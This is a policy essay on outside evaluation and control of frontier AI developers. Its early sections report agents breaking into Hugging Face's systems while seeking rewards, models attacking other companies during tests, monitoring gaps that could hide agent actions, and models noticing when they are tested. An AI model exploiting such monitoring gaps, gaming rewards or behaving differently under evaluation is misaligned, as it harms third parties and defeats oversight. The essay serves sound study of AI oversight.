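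Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to its systems on 16 July. OpenAI held its agents' records, but it concluded only on 20 July that the agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The attack had ended a week earlier.

Other developers had similar trouble. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems during the company's own tests, and that Anthropic initially missed this. One of Meta's models also compromised another company's systems during a test.

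The GovAI paper separates three ways in which a developer's monitoring of its agents can fail. The monitors may not cover an action, they may cover it but not flag it, or nobody may review the flag in time. Suppose monitors cover 90 per cent of what agents do and flag 80 per cent of the harmful actions they cover, and staff review half of the flags soon enough to intervene. The chance of stopping any one harmful action is:

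0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36

An attack that needs ten such actions would almost certainly fail if the developer had a separate 36 per cent chance of stopping each one:

1 − 0.64^10 ≈ 0.99

That figure is too optimistic, because a gap in coverage can apply to every action of the same kind. If the monitors skip one type of traffic, an agent using it can take ten thousand actions without being flagged.

Outsiders have found gaps like this at both companies. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. One fault left calls by subagents, the helpers an agent starts, unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it within a day. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to do the same at OpenAI. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*,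 the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had since patched the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but they have not verified this.

When a developer's own checks work, they can block a release, which no outside evaluator has the power to do. In September OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). But the company that decides whether to stop also bears the losses from stopping. OpenAI slowed its model development for a time after the Hugging Face attack, and complained of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

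### What tests of a finished model miss

Before 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models through an API. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described such assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them. METR (2026) conducted one on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and published a summary on 26 June, about two weeks before the attack. METR had access to the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the summary.

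Even a very good test of this kind would probably not have caught the attack. The attack mainly involved an internal model, and GPT-5.6 Sol played only a minor part. It also depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's sandboxes, what its monitors missed, and the ability of hundreds of agents to share discoveries. An evaluator who sends tasks to one model over the internet can't examine any of this.

Access to internal models helps with only part of the problem. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and answered a long questionnaire. This let METR learn what the models could do and what the companies believed about their own safeguards. It could test whether those beliefs were right only at Anthropic, where it had an employee on site.

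Some models can also tell when somebody is testing them. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive model with this ability could behave well in tests and differently in use. Charnock and colleagues cite a study in which the share of cases where OpenAI's o3 mentioned being evaluated rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent during one stage of training.

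Hacker-Opus, a model that Anthropic found to seek rewards, is more direct evidence. Anthropic's automated alignment tests detected no severe misalignment in it, yet it readily took part in a simulation of the Hugging Face attack. So a test can reveal this behaviour if its designers know what to simulate, but METR had no such incident to copy in June.

Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine training as well as the finished product, because a model may start to scheme, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal while appearing to follow instructions, and later learn to express its reasoning in more innocent terms. The released version would then show no trace of a problem that was visible halfway through training. Apollo accepts that developers understand their own training runs better than any outsider could, but argues that outsiders can build up expertise on scheming and use it at several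 companies. They can also examine secret material and publish only their conclusions, which gives the public some assurance without revealing the secrets to competitors. A small sample of training data is often enough, and is of little use to a rival. Apollo concedes that this is worthwhile only if such reviews become normal, because one cooperative developer wouldn't give evaluators enough work to justify building the expertise.

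### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack, OpenAI allowed a small team to investigate on its premises. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of the team's report, names them as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They had planned two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, to address gaps in the data.

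Their most useful finding concerned the agents' motive, a large part of which seems to have been a drive to understand how the scoring program worked. Researchers had seen o3, a model from 2025, become more inclined to seek rewards during training, so the cause may predate this one badly built sandbox. If so, repairing the sandbox would not remove it.

The investigation had serious limits. The team couldn't put questions to the main model, which OpenAI had shut down, or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far too much to read. The material included about 1,300 agent transcripts, and three people working for six days would have had to get through:

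1,300 ÷ (3 × 6) ≈ 72 transcripts per person per day

The investigators gave most of this work to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in API credits. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt as later admitting that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Charnock and colleagues point out that the terms let OpenAI redact almost any non-public information. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. That is reassuring about this report, but a less cooperative company could have removed much more under the same terms.

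The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log all incidents of this kind and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. METR had already documented dozens of these incidents across the major developers.

### The design of an embedded assessment

The GovAI paper appeared in September 2026, partly in response to the attack. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access comparable to that of employees who do similar work, including to the developer's internal systems, staff and documents. They usually work in the company's offices and on its laptops. This can also be safer for the developer, because it doesn't have to send access credentials over the internet. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, though the key only gave access to public models.

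Charnock and colleagues list seven questions for the two sides to settle before work begins. On scope, they want evaluators to examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the sandboxes and permissions that restrict those agents, and the models' alignment.

They recommend gathering information from live systems, staff and documents together, because each source can expose errors in the others. For example, a company might claim in a document that its monitor catches 95 per cent of attacks. A test of the live monitor might show that the attacks in the company's study were weak, and an engineer might mention that the monitor was off for most of March.

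According to the paper, evaluators should stay at AI companies permanently, which answers both how long an assessment should last and when it should take place. A fixed visit costs less and is easier to plan, but developers change their systems so often that the findings soon go out of date. A company that chooses the dates may also invite evaluators when it expects a good result. Nuclear and food inspectors deal with this by arriving unannounced, but that is harder at an AI company, where a visitor may need vetting, a managed laptop and an escort before seeing anything important.

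The contract should guarantee access, protect evaluators from lawsuits over work within the agreed scope, and set rules for handling secrets. Evaluators should have no significant commercial ties to the developer. The paper recommends a detailed public report at least every three months. The developer could redact narrow categories of sensitive information but could not remove a finding because it was embarrassing. The evaluators would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

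Escalation is the weakest part of the plan. Findings would go to a senior employee responsible for safety, and serious or unresolved ones to the board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues would like the worst cases to reach a government eventually, but expect this to be difficult while companies take part voluntarily. Until then, evaluators might have no power to stop the problems they find, even with access to nearly everything.

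The paper's comparisons with other industries show that evaluators have less leverage over AI companies than federal inspectors have over slaughterhouses. In the United States, nobody may slaughter an animal for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present, so an inspector can stop production by leaving, whereas an evaluator who leaves an AI company stops only the evaluation.

### What Anthropic has done

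On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its internal risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. METR may publish its views on the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance,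 and METR may publicly dispute those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

Anthropic's employees can share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees may know of problems that nobody has written down. The arrangement excludes model architecture, which could be a problem because a model's design can affect how well anyone can monitor it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for competitors. The company intends to share architectural details when the need is strong enough.

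METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report but needs the company's approval to publish.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the team is far too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and that Anthropic's own comparison with bank examiners counts against it because large banks get whole teams. He has a point about volume, as the investigators at OpenAI found. But team size isn't all that matters, and American nuclear plants can have as few as two resident inspectors each. A nuclear plant changes far more slowly than an AI company, though, and its inspectors represent a regulator that can shut it down.

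Anthropic has so far kept its pledge on access and publication, but it is too early to tell how much the deeper access adds. Between the announcement and early November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. It had already done this kind of work without being based in Anthropic's offices.

### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for what it calls a first phase. The terms differ a good deal.

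| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encouraged models to subvert safeguards, whether they have tried to, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on scope |
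| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models; a longer follow-up intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

OpenAI argues that assessors will see material that outsiders rarely see, including unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. It expects them to find failures that its own staff had not anticipated. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company also says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September.

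Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team may speak freely only to staff on an approved list, though OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The NPR story, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), also reports OpenAI's response that embedded assessments have no common standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

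Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week and the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If the logs are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes. But some problems leave no record, just as the repair methods in Crozier's tobacco factories left none, and the rule makes those problems the hardest to publish.

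Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, makes the more basic objection that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, though such checks were the main purpose of Amodei's original proposal. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR had proposed a wider study of misalignment than the one it got. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's assignment resembles contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

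Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, and who had worked closely with the Hugging Face investigators, see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that outside auditors were haggling over small improvements in access during his last week, and that colleagues couldn't explain why this was necessary after Altman's pledge. *Mother Jones* calls the terms "a far cry" from public transparency. The researchers have an obvious grievance, and the magazine's owner is suing OpenAI over copyright, but their complaint rests largely on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published themselves.

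The agreements fall short of employee-like access. The lack of common standards may explain why each assessor got different terms, but not why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised, or less than Anthropic had given METR a month before. The assessments could still be valuable, since METR's sample from a training run may reveal behaviour that no API test would show. But they are best suited to finding faults in areas that OpenAI has agreed to open up, and the next serious problem may lie outside them.

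### Powers that don't need consent

Government experts can depend on a firm's permission as much as private ones do. In July 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing body, examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and found two new security flaws. Combined with a trick that hijacked the agent, the flaws let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. But OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) makes clear that CAISI was working under a voluntary agreement, so OpenAI could have declined the examination.

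Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. Article 93 lets it call on a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market.

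Article 101 backs this up with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

A finding by the Commission can therefore stop a product from being sold in Europe. That power would have been much less useful against the Hugging Face attack. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, although it also expects developers of the most capable models to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life. Lawyers could argue about which rule covers an unreleased model that attacks another company during a test. Withdrawing a model from sale also doesn't stop its developer from running it in an American data centre. Finally, the Commission has to know enough to ask the right questions, whereas an evaluator inside the company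 might learn of a problem in conversation with staff.

Illinois will require regular audits under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue will have to hire an independent auditor and publish a summary of the results. Under California's SB 53, developers themselves supply the summaries of internal risk that the state receives.

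The Illinois auditor will check each year whether the company complies with the law, whose requirements include publishing a safety framework that the company writes itself. A developer with a modest framework may therefore pass more easily than one with an ambitious one. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. An unfavorable audit gives the public and the state something specific to act on, though it won't halt a training run.

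Auditors will also need a way to test models without revealing their questions, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass. A pilot at Google DeepMind has shown one way to hide the evaluator's prompts from Google. This could make tests of dangerous abilities harder to game, but it wouldn't show whether anyone reads the alerts from the company's own monitors.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the week the company announced its four assessors. According to ITPro, he alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest these claims in court. If the figure of 80 is roughly right, the outside investigators spent their six days on a very small part of the problem.

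Unlike an invited evaluator, a court can compel a company to produce internal messages, make employees testify under oath, and order the company to change its conduct. But lawsuits of this size usually take years unless the parties settle, while the agents' campaign took about a week. A judge could impose some restrictions sooner with a temporary order, though the state would first need evidence that the danger was continuing.

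Lawsuits may also make developers more reluctant to invite evaluators in. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An evaluator's notes could likewise be used as evidence against the company that admitted the evaluator. While assessments are voluntary, developers that refuse them have the advantage of avoiding this risk. A law requiring every large developer to admit evaluators would remove that advantage.

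## Who holds the controls: states, firms and the concentration of power

A law that requires developers to admit evaluators works only if the government that passes it has authority over those developers. Kenya could pass such a law, but OpenAI's main offices are in California, and staff there could turn a Kenyan inspector away. Similarly, a government gains leverage from any control point only if it can command whoever holds it or someone the holder depends on.

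| Control point | Main holders | Governments with direct authority |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Advanced AI chips | Nvidia (design), TSMC (manufacture) | United States, Taiwan |
| Rented computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States, and the country where the data centre stands |
| Frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Moonshot | United States or China |
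| Downloaded weights | Anyone with a copy | Wherever the user happens to live |

The United States appears in most rows, and it can also pressure ASML, whose machines contain American technology. In June 2026 a letter from the commerce secretary was enough to take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. But the US government rarely gives AI companies such orders, only partly because it lacks the legal power.

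### Why governments hold back

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that governments in market economies depend on companies' decisions about what to build, where to build it and how many people to hire, because voters blame governments for a bad economy. A government can forbid a company to do many things, but it can't easily order one to invest, so it has to make investing attractive. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. *The Market as Prison* (1982) added that business doesn't need to conspire, or even lobby, to hold this position. If a new rule makes investment less profitable, companies invest less, people lose their jobs, and officials learn to avoid such rules.

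Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, distinguished two kinds of power in *States and Markets* (1988). Relational power gets someone to do what they otherwise wouldn't, while structural power shapes the framework within which others make their choices. She argued that structural power comes from control over security, production, credit and knowledge. Nvidia's CUDA software is a good example of structural power in AI, since Nvidia doesn't have to threaten developers to keep them on its chips when their code depends on CUDA.

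*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) adds cloud platforms, supply chains and technical standards to Strange's list. Herrera argues that whoever controls them sets the terms on which others can use AI. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test this claim against data.

Theories of structural power can be hard to disprove, because a theorist can credit business power for light regulation and explain strict regulation by saying that business didn't really mind it. The political scientist David Vogel also challenged Lindblom by pointing out that American companies lost a series of fights over pollution and consumer safety in the 1960s and 1970s. It is more useful to ask what a particular government would lose by giving a particular order. With AI companies, it might lose investment or a product that its own agencies use.

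### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

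- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

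Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. The companies will meet to develop the standards themselves, and none of the four layers requires a report to the government. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the message to the companies as "police yourselves". An executive order issued the same day binds federal agencies, but it directs them to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days.

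Lindblom would have expected an accord like this from a government that wants AI investment and fears slowing it. But the accord would look the same if officials simply disliked regulation. Companies weren't united against rules either. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for regulation of all American frontier developers, while the administration favoured growth. Lindblom could reply that officials may fear a slowdown whatever any one executive asks for, but the accord would still be weak evidence for his theory.

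The accord may still have some effect. It says that turning these steps into law may make sense later, and companies that have publicly accepted outside audits would find it awkward to call such audits unworkable. For now, though, a signatory that ignores the accord mainly risks its reputation.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The accord didn't test the government's need for AI products, because nobody refused to supply anything. Anthropic had refused seven months earlier. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed.

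American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The government version of Claude scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The company can watch and block ordinary customers' requests, but it had no technical means of enforcing its terms with the department, so its only real leverage was to refuse a contract.

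In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security and shutting it out of defence work. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

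After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced a ban on defence contractors doing business with it. Hegseth's department relied on two different laws for its supply-chain labels, so Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Officials had backed away from their claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, and the judge found no good reason to believe the company would sabotage its own model. She accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but held that it could not punish a company for criticising the government.

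On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other label two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. The majority considered the company's motives irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

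The department may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' defence work, but this ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

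Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, and he has mostly been right. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration that would finish about seven months after the ban. The department still needed Claude enough to keep negotiating after the ban and, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, to require the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. But it would not accept the two restrictions, as Emerson's theory would predict for a buyer with other suppliers.

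The replacement may come with similar terms. OpenAI says its defence contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The contracts' exact wording could matter a great deal. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the department objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's insistence on them or its public campaign for them.

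The government also still wants Anthropic's best models. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted public-sector security teams could now use Claude Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's government cloud. Some participants in an earlier pilot reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months, though Anthropic hasn't published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed.

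The government could make a refusal very expensive (Anthropic estimates its lost business in the billions of dollars), but it did not get Claude on its own terms. The government never used the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether a court would have let it force Anthropic to supply Claude. Structural power seems to have protected Anthropic from being shut out completely, but not from punishment.

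### States without chips or laboratories

Most governments couldn't have started such a dispute, because they have no frontier developer to threaten. Few have much compute either. In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins mapped one part of the world's compute, the GPUs that customers could rent from the largest cloud companies. They called countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North", and countries whose chips were better suited to running models the "Compute South". Only about 30 countries had any of these GPUs. The rest, roughly five in six of the world's states, were "Compute Deserts".

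For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues used public records and reports to compile a dataset of 500 large AI computing clusters from 2019 to 2025. The United States had about 75 per cent of the clusters' total performance and China about 15 per cent. Companies' share rose from about 40 per cent to 80 per cent over the period, while the share held by governments and universities fell.

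Both studies have large gaps. The cloud count leaves out private clusters such as Meta's. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners may disclose less than American ones. New data centres will also have changed the figures since. But these errors would have to be enormous for most states to have a meaningful share.

Hosting chips doesn't give a country full control of them. Malaysia can inspect a data centre on its territory or cut off the electricity, but the US government decides whether the owner can buy more chips. Herrera similarly argues that countries such as Spain and Chile may use AI widely without controlling the finance, infrastructure or technology behind it.

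A government can refuse companies access to its market even if few frontier developers are based there. The European Union has few, yet its AI Act applies to any company that sells a general-purpose model there. EU rules can also affect products sold elsewhere, because a company that has changed a product for Europe may find it cheaper to sell the same version everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect".

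This works best for large markets. Suppose that complying with a safety rule would cost a developer $30 million a year. It will comply to keep a market worth $500 million a year in profit, but it will leave a country worth $5 million. If ten such countries adopt the same rule and accept the same paperwork, the developer stands to lose more than it would save by leaving:

10 × $5 million = $50 million

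This is a coalition of weak parties in Emerson's sense. It requires a lot of agreement, though, and each member has a reason to defect by offering the developer an exemption in return for a new data centre.

Even a coalition that controls market access can do little about unreleased models or downloaded weights. Lindblom's problem applies here too, because a country that blocks a model deprives its own hospitals and businesses of it, and the threat becomes less believable as they come to rely on the model more.

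### The case against strong controls

Strong controls over AI carry risks too. A government that can ration compute could refuse it to political opponents, and one that can read every chatbot request would learn a lot about what its citizens fear and plan. Watching a whole population used to take an enormous staff, but Lazar (2024) points out in *Automatic Authorities* that automated surveillance is neither labour-intensive nor expensive.

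The philosopher Lazar judges power over people by its degree (how strongly it affects them), its scope (how much of their lives it covers) and its concentration (how many people one holder has power over). An agency that could disable any AI chip in the country would rank high on all three.

In the Anthropic dispute, Judge Lin found that officials had used a national-security power to make an example of a critic. If the same officials had also had authority to ration chips, they could have stopped Anthropic from training models at all. The courts haven't settled whether officials retaliated, since the appeals court rejected that claim in the case before it, but Judge Lin's finding is enough to make the danger more than hypothetical.

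Controls can also strengthen large companies. If a licence to train models costs $20 million a year in audits and staff, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but half for one that earns $40 million. Rules that require cloud companies to inspect their customers would also have Amazon, Microsoft and Google checking customers who compete with them.

Those customers already depend heavily on the large cloud companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, reported in 2025 that Microsoft had a right to 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, on top of what OpenAI paid for computing. Even CoreWeave, a newer cloud company, relied on Microsoft for most of its business. A duty to inspect would give the large cloud companies another reason to ask what their rivals are training.

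### Limiting whoever holds the controls

The simplest safeguard is to limit controls to the largest training runs and leave ordinary users alone. This is a good answer to the fear of mass surveillance, and it spares small developers the cost of a licence. But it does not protect a company above the threshold that has annoyed the government. The controls will also cover more training runs if the government keeps lowering the threshold as algorithms improve.

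Privacy-preserving checks limit what the overseer learns. For example, a chip might prove that a training run stayed below an agreed size without revealing the data or the model. If engineers can make such checks reliable, they would answer much of the objection to inspection. But a government can still deny a company chips, even if it knows nothing about the company's models.

Courts can review how officials use a power, and one in California did, but its ruling came six months after the ban, when the Defense Department was already well into replacing Claude. The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the label while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained" risk of financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a conflict. Judges tend to defer most on national security, which is also the usual justification for controls on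 AI. Courts therefore probably deter the crudest abuses, but a company may fail before it can benefit from winning.

Shared control would require several bodies to agree before anyone could cut off a user. Suppose that each of three bodies, acting independently, has a 10 per cent chance of supporting an abusive order and a 20 per cent chance of blocking a justified one. If all three must agree:

chance that an abusive order succeeds = 0.1^3 = 0.001

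chance that a justified order fails = 1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 0.49

If all three agencies must agree, abuse becomes very rare, but the control also fails about half the time when it is needed. Requiring only two to agree gives a better balance, with about a 3 per cent chance of abuse and about a 10 per cent chance of failure. These figures assume that the agencies decide independently, but three agencies whose heads serve at the pleasure of the same president might act as one. Sharing control between countries would make independent decisions more likely, but would be much harder to negotiate.

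Of the four safeguards, shared control comes closest to addressing the fear of political abuse, because only it stops a single holder from deciding alone before any abuse occurs. None of the four does much to reduce the advantage that large companies already have. Leaving AI uncontrolled doesn't spread power evenly either. Lazar notes that developers already govern their users when a model automatically refuses requests that break the company's terms. The objection is a stronger argument for designing controls carefully than for having none.

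### Measuring who has power

Arguments about the concentration of power would be easier to settle if someone measured it. In *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a composite score to track how power shifts among groups such as technology companies, policymakers, researchers and civil society. The score would combine dimensions of power such as its bases, means, scope and degree. They hope it could do for AI what the Human Development Index did for economic policy, which was to draw attention to factors other than income.

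The index doesn't exist yet. Kim and colleagues follow a ten-step handbook for building such measures, and their paper covers the theoretical step. They recommend choosing the final indicators by the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

Weighting the index will be difficult. If a company scores 90 for compute and 10 for authority to make rules, while a government scores 10 and 90, equal weights give both a total of 50 and the index shows no disparity. If compute counts for three-quarters of the total, the company leads by 70 to 30. Kim and colleagues know that reducing power to one number, or to resources such as money, is a common mistake. They want to keep several dimensions in view, but policymakers may still quote only the total.

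The index also covers only episodic power, meaning power that someone exercises. This makes measurement easier, since an order or a refusal leaves a record. But the officials Lindblom describes avoid a rule because they expect it would lead companies to invest less, even if no company does anything to stop it. An index of exercised power could miss that influence entirely.

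## The four controls compared on the same problems

A single score would be no better at ranking the controls than at ranking their holders. Restricting chips may slow a foreign laboratory, but it does nothing about someone who has already downloaded a model. It is more informative to try all four controls on the same problems, one for each goal that overseers commonly have:

- A rival state's laboratory wants to train a frontier model.
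- A small group wants help with making a biological weapon.
- A developer's internal model acts outside its authority.
- Two states agree to cap the size of training runs.

In the table, a control is "needed" if nothing else could replace it for that goal, and it "helps" if something else could. The reversibility column shows whether an overseer who restricts something by mistake can undo the decision. Entries marked (E) are based on events or experiments, while the others, which are the majority, are based on argument.

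| Problem and control | Needed? | Can the overseer see and act? | In time? | Reversible? | Main holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival laboratory: compute | Needed | Acts at the sale, sees little afterwards (E) | Causes a delay of unknown length (E) | Partly (E) | American, Taiwanese and Dutch firms |
| Rival laboratory: data | Little use | Neither, for web text | No | Yes | Countless websites and sellers |
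| Rival laboratory: model access | Helps | Partly | Only against distillation | Yes (E) | Developers |
| Rival laboratory: monitoring | Needed to enforce chip rules (E) | Sees some data centres abroad | If checks precede shipment | Yes | Exporters, data centres, intelligence agencies |
| Biological weapon: compute | Little use | Neither | No | Yes | Anyone with about ten chips |
| Biological weapon: data | Needed for downloadable models | Acts before training, sees no users | If done before release (E) | By further training (E) | Developers, biology laboratories |
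| Biological weapon: model access | Needed for hosted models | Both, on the interface (E) | Until an equivalent is downloadable | Yes (E) | Developers |
| Biological weapon: monitoring | Needed for hosted models | Sees hosted use only | Sometimes | Yes | Developers |
| Internal model: compute | Helps | Can stop a run, can't see its purpose | If someone raises the alarm | Yes | Developer, cloud company |
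| Internal model: data | Little use | Acts before training only | No | By further training | Developer |
| Internal model: model access | Helps | Acts through permissions, which failed in July (E) | If set beforehand | Yes | Developer |
| Internal model: monitoring | Needed | Saw too little in July (E) | Too late in July (E) | Yes | Developer |
| Training cap: compute | Needed | Counts known chips, misses smuggled ones (E) | If the count is nearly complete | Yes | Both states |
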